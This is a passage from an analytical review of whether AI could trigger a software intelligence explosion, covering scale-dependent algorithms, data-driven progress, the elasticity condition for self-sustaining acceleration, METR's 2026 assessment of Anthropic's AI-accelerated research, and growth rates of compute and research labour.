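The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, an old model by 2025. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and estimated a gain of more than 20,000 times. Ho points out that the paper's largest runs used 10^18 FLOP, and its largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17. The advantage of Transformers might start to grow more slowly or more quickly somewhere in the five or six orders of magnitude between those runs and 10^23 FLOP.

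The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding performance at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-dependent innovations still supplied most of it. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never made the same effort for LSTMs, so some of the gap may reflect less tuning of LSTMs.

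Cunningham and colleagues write that the paper shows "conclusively" that the usual model of software progress is wrong. Ho says it is not conclusive, which fits the evidence better. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, although studies comparing other designs have found little difference. The size of the effect at the scale of current models is still a guess.

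Even so, the result exposes a problem with measuring software progress. A developer could stop inventing, keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer, and increase its compute at the usual rate. Its software would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because every larger run widens the gap, but would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A steady historical trend of apparent software progress could therefore come from increasing the compute applied to one old invention.

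### What happens if better methods need more compute

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version of this idea. Economists usually calculate A by assuming

C = A × T

and dividing capabilities by training compute. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms now raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. The table shows the value of C after different changes from a starting point of A = T = 1.

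| Change | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| A rises tenfold | 10 | 1 |
| T rises tenfold | 10 | 10 |
| Both rise tenfold | 100 | 100 |

The last row shows why the dispute is hard to settle with historical data. When algorithms and training compute improve together, both equations give a hundredfold gain, and a researcher who divides C by T finds a tenfold software improvement under either one. The equations give different answers only when one input changes without the other, as in a software intelligence explosion.

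Under the usual equation, making software progress ten times faster raised the overall pace of AI progress to 4.8 times its historical level, or 4.2 times with training compute frozen. Under the alternative, algorithms would soon get ahead of training compute, and C would then equal T². If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, progress would settle at about 1.2 times the historical pace, however many AI researchers the developer ran. If training compute stopped growing, so would capabilities, but the unused algorithms would raise them as soon as the developer acquired more compute.

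The measured effect is much milder than in the alternative equation, where capabilities rise with the square of training compute once algorithms are plentiful. The fitted exponents imply that the LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer rises with the Transformer's compute to the power of 1.4. Transformers also beat LSTMs by a wide margin in the smallest experiments, so a better method can help a great deal without any growth in compute. Software progress should therefore slow but continue if training compute is frozen.

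In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tillman (2026) estimates how much more slowly efficiency would have improved if training compute had not grown. Using the earlier version of the MIT results, Tillman estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, and would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar comparison, in which efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier and 1.5 a year at small scale.

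If freezing training compute halves software progress, the freeze slows AI progress much more than it first appeared to. Without help from AI, overall progress would fall to 0.2 times its historical pace rather than 0.4. If research sped up tenfold, progress would run at 2.1 times the historical pace rather than 4.2. Research would have to speed up 4.7 times, rather than 2.4, just to maintain the historical pace.

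These figures may still overstate software's contribution. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress at fixed compute would be much slower in a period without an invention of that size. Gundlach and colleagues also treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas Tillman cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain grows with training compute.

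Post-training could follow the same pattern. Developers build reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. A small model seldom succeeds, so training has little to strengthen. Tillman thinks these methods probably depend strongly on scale. The MIT team measured how the benefit of pre-training methods changes with compute, but nobody has done the same for post-training.

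A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea, because a method that helps only in large runs may look ordinary or even harmful in a small test. Conversely, Tillman argues that if the Transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built version would beat an LSTM so easily in a 2026-sized run that researchers could hardly miss it.

### Whether researchers could aim at a fixed budget

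Researchers may have found scale-dependent methods because they were looking for them. Throughout the period the MIT team studied, developers expected training runs to grow each year, so they had strong reason to favour methods suited to larger runs and little reason to improve results at their current compute budget. Cunningham and colleagues call this *directed technical change*, meaning that the direction of research follows the resources researchers expect to have. A developer with permanently limited compute, or an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips, might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

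Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already work under such limits. The laboratories' record offers modest support at best. Academics have had good reason for years to find methods that work on small budgets, yet the MIT team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Academic groups are small, however, and an automated research effort might be thousands of times larger.

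Ho describes two ways such an effort could succeed. It might find many methods that help equally at every scale, or a few that scale so well that they bring large gains at the compute developers already have. A company that froze its largest run at today's size would still have many orders of magnitude more compute than the MIT experiments used, so it could immediately benefit from a method that works only in large runs. Ho suspects that both kinds of discovery are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have made more of them. He accepts that this is weak evidence about what AI systems far better than humans at research could find.

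Tillman makes a related argument that could favour an explosion. He suggests that each new scale of compute makes another set of methods possible, which researchers then gradually explore. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to the future, because the next set may be much richer than the last. If developers first scaled training to 10^32 FLOP and only then automated research, the automated researchers might find many methods that nobody could have discovered at 10^27 FLOP. Scale dependence is therefore a weaker argument against an explosion that begins after a large build-up of chips, although the build-up would still take time.

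### Better data as the hidden improvement

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gain came from better data. If so, software progress might depend less on scaling than the history of algorithms suggests. Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's more recent Qwen3. The two have nearly identical designs and training methods, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics problems, code and multiple-choice questions.

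Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience rather than a measurement. He notes that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI developers who pay experts to write questions and worked answers. He also proposes testing this directly by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute each time, to see whether the change in design or in data matters more.

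Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a fuller version of this test. They took one published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on text prediction, because losses on different data sets are not comparable. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave the same improvement as 12 times more compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave the same improvement as 3.7 times more compute.

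This supports Millidge on the balance between data and algorithms, but it does not support a fast rate of software progress at fixed compute. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data, the gain was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year. That is close to the 1.5 times a year that Cunningham and colleagues draw from the MIT work at small scale, and well below the threefold estimate from observed models. Patel and Han did not test some data and post-training methods, which may explain part of the difference, but they also suggest that some gains appear only in larger runs.

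The value of better data might also change with scale. Small models have little capacity, so developers have to choose their training data carefully. A large model can benefit from a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. Tillman cites one study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful once compute was high enough. Patel and Han's method also understates what algorithms have contributed. Many improvements in model design mainly prevented large training runs from failing rather than saving compute, and this benefit does not show up in experiments with small runs.

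Some of the largest data gains also depend on a larger training run. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a big one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a software efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but this leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Synthetic data, which is training text written by an existing model, often relies on a larger model in the same way. These methods help other developers catch up with less compute, but are less useful to a developer that already has the best model and cannot train a bigger one.

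Even so, Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for recent gains in capability that came without much growth in training compute. AI systems may also be well suited to improving data. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from trying different data and checking how the resulting model performed. Automated researchers could run such tests, though each test would still use experiment compute.

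### Whether data would run short

Fast progress in data cannot continue in its present form forever. Most of the data sets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting pages more carefully can improve the data only up to a point. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen once AI systems that do research have learned all that humans can teach them.

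Developers currently improve their training data largely by extracting knowledge people already have. For example, they hire bankers to build financial models, or turn existing software into exercises for reinforcement learning. Once AI systems surpass the best humans, there will be no better human work to copy, so the systems will have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by spending much longer than usual on each problem and then training on the results.

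New methods would create another difficulty. AI systems understand Transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI system invents a successor, no such material will exist, and current systems learn poorly from a handful of papers. They might do excellent research with existing methods but do worse with their own inventions until they had generated enough material to learn from.

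Forethought concludes that these data problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose successive steps in AI progress would have taken 4 months, 3.2 months and 2.6 months, each 20% shorter than the last. If poorer data make every step take 50% longer, they take 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months. Progress is slower throughout but still speeds up. Forethought estimates that data problems would probably at most double the time the explosion takes.

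This conclusion depends on the delay staying proportionally the same. If each step above human level made good data harder to produce, and the delay factor grew by a quarter each time, that growth would exactly cancel the 20% reduction and progress would no longer accelerate. The essay gives reasons to expect one-off losses, such as the end of easily copied human expertise, but there is no experience with superhuman training data outside narrow areas to test those reasons against.

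Forethought treats scale-dependent algorithms as the more serious threat. If software progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the returns to software research would also halve, which Forethought concedes "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 would give 0.6, well below the threshold of one. But this would count some of the loss twice, because they had already lowered their estimate to account for researchers having no new hardware scales to explore.

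### Ho's verdict and the experiments that could test it

Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent methods each explain a large part of measured software progress, but doubts that either explains all of it. Software seems to have improved faster than the threefold annual rate used in many estimates of the returns to research, which would raise those estimates. But if growing training compute produced much of the improvement, less of it came from researchers' work, which would lower them. On balance, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still gives roughly a 15% chance to the extreme outcome of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year.

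The most useful next step would be to repeat the ablations with much more compute. Ho calls for this, and for measurements of post-training and of what happens when researchers run short of compute. Patel and Han propose extending their experiment to larger scales to learn whether gains from data or from model design depend more on the size of the run. Comparing LSTMs with Transformers at 10^20 FLOP and above would show whether the gap keeps widening as the MIT team predicts. Recent inventions matter more to the future of a developer with frozen compute, so researchers would also need to test the methods and data of the past few years at several amounts of compute. If their advantage stays constant as compute grows, AI researchers could hope to keep finding such gains on fixed chips. If it grows with compute, part of the recent pace came from larger training runs and would disappear without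 them.

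## The view that AI labour helps but cannot yet sustain acceleration

AI systems already do part of the research at leading developers, so economists can begin to measure how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate that AI adds to research effort, but probably not enough to produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right, because feedback too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the pace of progress.

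### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better software makes models more capable. More capable models add to research effort, which produces better software. Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of each link with an elasticity.

| Link | What the elasticity measures |
|---|---|
| Capability response | Percentage rise in capabilities, C, when software efficiency, A, rises by 1% |
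| Research response | Percentage rise in research effort, R, when C rises by 1% |
| Return to research, r | Growth rate of A divided by growth rate of R, when both grow steadily |

Progress sustains its own acceleration when

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

The condition follows from the research law. When software efficiency rises by 1%, further ideas become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of software by β%. But research effort also rises, by the capability response times the research response, and each extra 1% of effort raises the growth rate by λ%. The growth rate rises on balance if λ times the product of the two responses is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition, because r is λ/β.

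Eth and Davidson's test of whether r is above one is the special case in which the two responses multiply to exactly one.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even a fully automated laboratory would slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Under their condition for acceleration, it could also begin while people still did some of the research.

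### The calibration

To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. This gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

Capability, C, is defined as e^ECI, so a gain of 0.01 ECI points raises C by about 1%. At Epoch's rate of 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of effective compute, a 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points. This raises C by about 6.5%, so the capability response is about 6.5.

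The remaining quantity is the research response, which is how much a higher score raises research effort. If 1% better software adds 0.065 points, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1% for the loop to sustain itself. One point therefore has to raise it by about 15% (1% ÷ 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by about 15%.

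Nobody has measured the effect of such a switch. Cunningham and colleagues instead look at a longer period, beginning in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers in a 2026 survey reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was

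ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. The three elasticities then multiply to 0.56. Doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, when the loop needs it to double.

### How firm the verdict is

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They do not work through the alternatives in the table below, but their formula gives the results directly.

| Software progress per year | Productivity gain over 16 points | Extra research effort needed per point | Extra research effort estimated per point | Product of the three elasticities |
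|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 times | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

The rows with tenfold progress use Ho's best guess for software progress and still assume that research effort triples. This raises the return to research to ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and lowers the requirement to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate exceeds that, which reverses the conclusion that AI labour cannot yet sustain acceleration.

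If the true gain was only twofold, the conclusion is again that AI labour cannot yet sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high even as a measure of people's work, and labour is only one input to research. If labour and experiments each have a weight of one half, quadrupling what researchers get done only doubles research effort.

Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If this inference averaged a tenth of research spending over those six months, and the other inputs kept tripling each year, total research effort was growing nearly sevenfold a year. Even with tenfold software progress, the requirement would be about 13% per point, and 9% would again fall short.

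The response may have increased recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 17%, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

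Scale-dependent innovations, by contrast, make acceleration harder to sustain. The capability response of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it applies to software only if better software is as good as more compute. If software improvements raised capabilities by half as much with training compute fixed, each point would have to add 31% to research effort.

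Cunningham and colleagues also propose estimating the research response from spending. They multiply γ, the value of a better model relative to more copies, by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 per point, so a response of 15% would require a share of at least half. At the lower value of γ, even the whole budget would not be quite enough. No developer publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, so this method supports their verdict. It also shows how experiments could keep the loop weak even after full automation. If experiments still took half the budget once AI had replaced every human researcher, the product would be at most 0.98 with a return to research of 1.

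### What researchers say AI is worth to them

Surveys outside Anthropic have found smaller gains. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The median increase in speed was 3 times, but METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value.

Respondents to the same survey thought AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, a rise of 54% in a year. Even if the ECI rose by only ten points over that year, the gain was about 4% per point. Respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a smaller proportional rise than in the year before, so they did not expect growth in AI's help to speed up.

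Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead used the amount of code Anthropic produces. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. On that assumption, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in research, eight times as much coding multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and AI may well write longer code than people do.

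METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. The fourfold figure in the calibration also comes from staff describing their own productivity.

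### How the feedback could weaken

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a product above one might lead only to a *growth spurt*. AI may improve some parts of model training quickly and others hardly at all. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to almost nothing, training would become only about twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already achieves 50% of a chip's theoretical performance can become at most twice as fast.

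AI could also speed up progress in narrow skills without doing the same for broader ones. Software developers can check an optimised algorithm quickly, but it takes longer to tell whether a new design will make a model better at unfamiliar work. The loop might therefore accelerate progress in coding, mathematics and algorithm design while abilities that are harder to check improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than general acceleration, though they accept that narrow gains could lead to broader ones.

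In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) makes a similar case from the practice of building language models. He expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but thinks a runaway explosion requires a closed self-improvement loop that yields bigger improvements each time and loses no efficiency as it runs. He predicts that efficiency losses will grow instead, with agents repeating more work as developers put more of them on a problem, and expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential.

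Much of Lambert's argument concerns the kind of research that AI can do. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a small model predicts text. A better score does not always make a model more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the developer must preserve the model's other abilities.

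Lambert also cites the *complexity brake*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The research law already allows for this through β, and for duplicated work through λ. Lambert therefore gives reasons to expect a lower return to research, and a lower research response if AI helps only with narrow tasks. He does not estimate the size of these losses, so we cannot conclude from his argument that the product stays below one.

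### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, argued in 2026 that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same product of elasticities as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate puts that product between 0.1 and 0.2 today. In their calibration, that range implies that AI raised research effort by only 30% to 60% over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

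Some of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of how often its models complete real research tasks without human help. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and much the same in July alone.

Benchmarks suggest that models can complete far longer tasks than OpenAI's measurements on its own research indicate. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Using Epoch's rule of thumb that task length doubles with every five ECI points, Naam calculated task lengths of about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Four hours is 16 times the length that OpenAI measured.

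Naam acknowledges that the tasks are not comparable. The flat record may also understate progress, because researchers tend to hand over harder work as models improve. A task that takes 15 minutes in July may be harder for a model than one that took 15 minutes in January. More importantly, the loop does not require AI to work alone. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still make its user much more productive, and the research response includes that gain.

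Anthropic's automation index is open to a similar objection. It rates Claude's role in the company's research tasks. Naam notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of them but completes none autonomously. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models for the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how much more of it gets done. If people still do the slowest steps, Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and add little to total output.

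Direct comparisons with researchers show rapid improvement on some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still solve few complex debugging problems. This fits Lambert's view that agents do best when they have one thing to improve.

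### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study measured the pace of progress itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, and they published their findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and on spending to run AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. The blogger thezvi quotes much of METR's text in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

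METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was also that progress had about doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Unreleased models account for part of the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

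METR then tried to find the cause. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

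On that estimate, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR credits the speedup to the use of AI, but this does not mean that labour caused it instead of compute, because AI researchers run on inference chips. Anthropic could have increased their contribution with better models, more inference chips, or both, and ruling out faster growth in training compute does not show which.

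Staff estimates of their own productivity were far higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, the doubling would satisfy Cunningham and colleagues' original condition if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But according to Infobae, METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

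Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the causes would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by exactly how much.

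The benchmark figure is also limited because the index mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, where both Lambert and Cunningham et al. expect the fastest gains. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. METR thought it could equally have underestimated the acceleration, particularly if AI was about to take over more research tasks.

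### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. As Rodriguez explains, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

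The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are compatible, because the lower figures leave out some of the newest models and all three fall within METR's confidence interval. It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the total speed-up is close to twofold but the part that METR credits to AI is nearer 1.7. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the report and Anthropic's policy as implying that the company had already crossed it.

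The extent of the acceleration in August is disputed. METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day as its main findings. METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. McCandlish has promised a further report with Anthropic's own analysis.

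### What a doubled pace says about the loop

A simple calculation reconciles METR's result with the verdict of Cunningham and colleagues. Let s be the product of the three elasticities, and let P be the pace of AI progress relative to what human researchers, experiments and growing training compute would produce without feedback. If the outside inputs keep growing at their old rates and s stays constant, the pace eventually settles where

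P = 1 + sP, so P = 1 / (1 − s)

The 1 is the contribution of the outside inputs, and sP is what the feedback adds. If s is 0.5, the pace doubles. But the loop still depends on the outside inputs, and progress slows if they stop growing.

With Cunningham and colleagues' central value of 0.56 for s, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as before. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up corresponds to an s of 0.47, and its confidence interval to values from 0.33 to 0.64. A loop about half as strong as sustained acceleration requires would therefore be expected to double the pace. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would give a pace only 1.1 to 1.25 times the old one, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range.

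The calculation assumes that the pace has settled. If s were above one, the pace would also pass through 1.9 as it rose, so a single measurement cannot rule out such a loop. For the loop to exist, the growth rate would have to keep rising without faster growth in people or chips. thezvi thinks this may happen soon and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. This assumes that AI's contribution keeps growing as it has, and one year of data since the trend changed is little evidence for that.

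METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion. The finding also applies to a company that is still adding chips.

The industry-wide growth rates of 4.5 times for training compute and 3 times for software allow a rough estimate of what would happen to such a company if its training compute stopped growing. To raise the overall pace to 1.9 times its historical level while training compute grew as before, software progress would have had to become about 3.1 times as fast. If it kept that speed after training compute stopped growing, overall progress would fall to 1.3 times its historical pace. If the freeze also halved software progress, as the research on scale-dependent innovations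 suggests it might, overall progress would fall to 0.7 times its historical pace, and the acceleration METR measured would not be enough to replace the lost growth in compute.

### The measurements that would help most

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that AI companies could share without revealing their methods. Spending is one of the largest gaps in the public data. Companies could publish how much of their research budget goes on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how fast each part is growing. This would improve the estimate of the return to research and provide the number missing from the method based on γ. Figures for the training compute of models since 2024 would narrow the range of estimates for software progress, which is wide enough on its own to change the conclusion about whether AI labour can sustain acceleration.

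Measuring the research response, or how much extra capability adds to productivity, needs an experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial. A developer could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much useful research they complete. If the two models were one ECI point apart, the result could replace the 9% currently used in the condition, which comes from a staff survey. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the response is rising towards the threshold.

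## How fast compute and research labour are growing

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort triples every year when they judged AI's feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration. That figure averages inputs that have grown at very different speeds. For years, compute grew faster than the number of AI researchers. In 2026, labour by AI systems began to grow faster than either, though it also needs chips.

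### Compute, people and agents

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. The largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A developer's total compute also covers experiments and customers' requests. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total over several years. It gave the total as electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years, or roughly fourfold a year.

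The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT. The capacity manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds it has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will also fall towards 2.5 times a year, because recent chips will make up most of it.

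The number of researchers has grown more slowly than compute. Tadepalli estimates that it has grown about 2.4-fold a year at leading AI companies. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an Epoch figure of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. At that rate, OpenAI's compute per employee grew about 2.5-fold a year. In a software intelligence explosion, compute per researcher would fall instead.

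AI agents are already changing the balance between compute and research labour. One sign is that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference has risen 100-fold. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now run for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, up from 0.5.

| Input | Growth | Period | Source |
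|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5 times a year | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4 times a year | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Total AI chip capacity | 3.3 times a year | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| New AI chip capacity per quarter | 2.5 times a year | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Research staff at leading companies | 2.4 times a year | Estimate from 2026 | Tadepalli |
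| OpenAI's staff | 1.6 times a year | Estimate from 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Coding inference as a share of OpenAI's research compute | 100 times in total | Six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Agent running time per OpenAI researcher | 11 times in total | Reported in November 2026 | iXBT |

### Why 100 times the inference is not 100 times the research

The hundredfold rise is partly a one-off, because coding inference's share of research compute cannot exceed 100% and so must have started at 1% or less. Once agents have the largest share OpenAI will give them, the company can run more of them only by adding chips or using its chips more efficiently. A better guide to the lasting rate may be the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold.

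Spending on agents cannot keep growing at its current speed either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of inference a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, consistent with Epoch AI's finding that it doubles roughly every month. Another year of monthly doubling would bring it to almost $10 million a day per researcher.

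The growth figure also depends heavily on what is counted. In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise in output for the typical research employee since December. Running time rose only elevenfold. These figures cover somewhat different periods, and all of them measure activity. A day of an agent's running time may achieve much more or much less than a day of a person's work.

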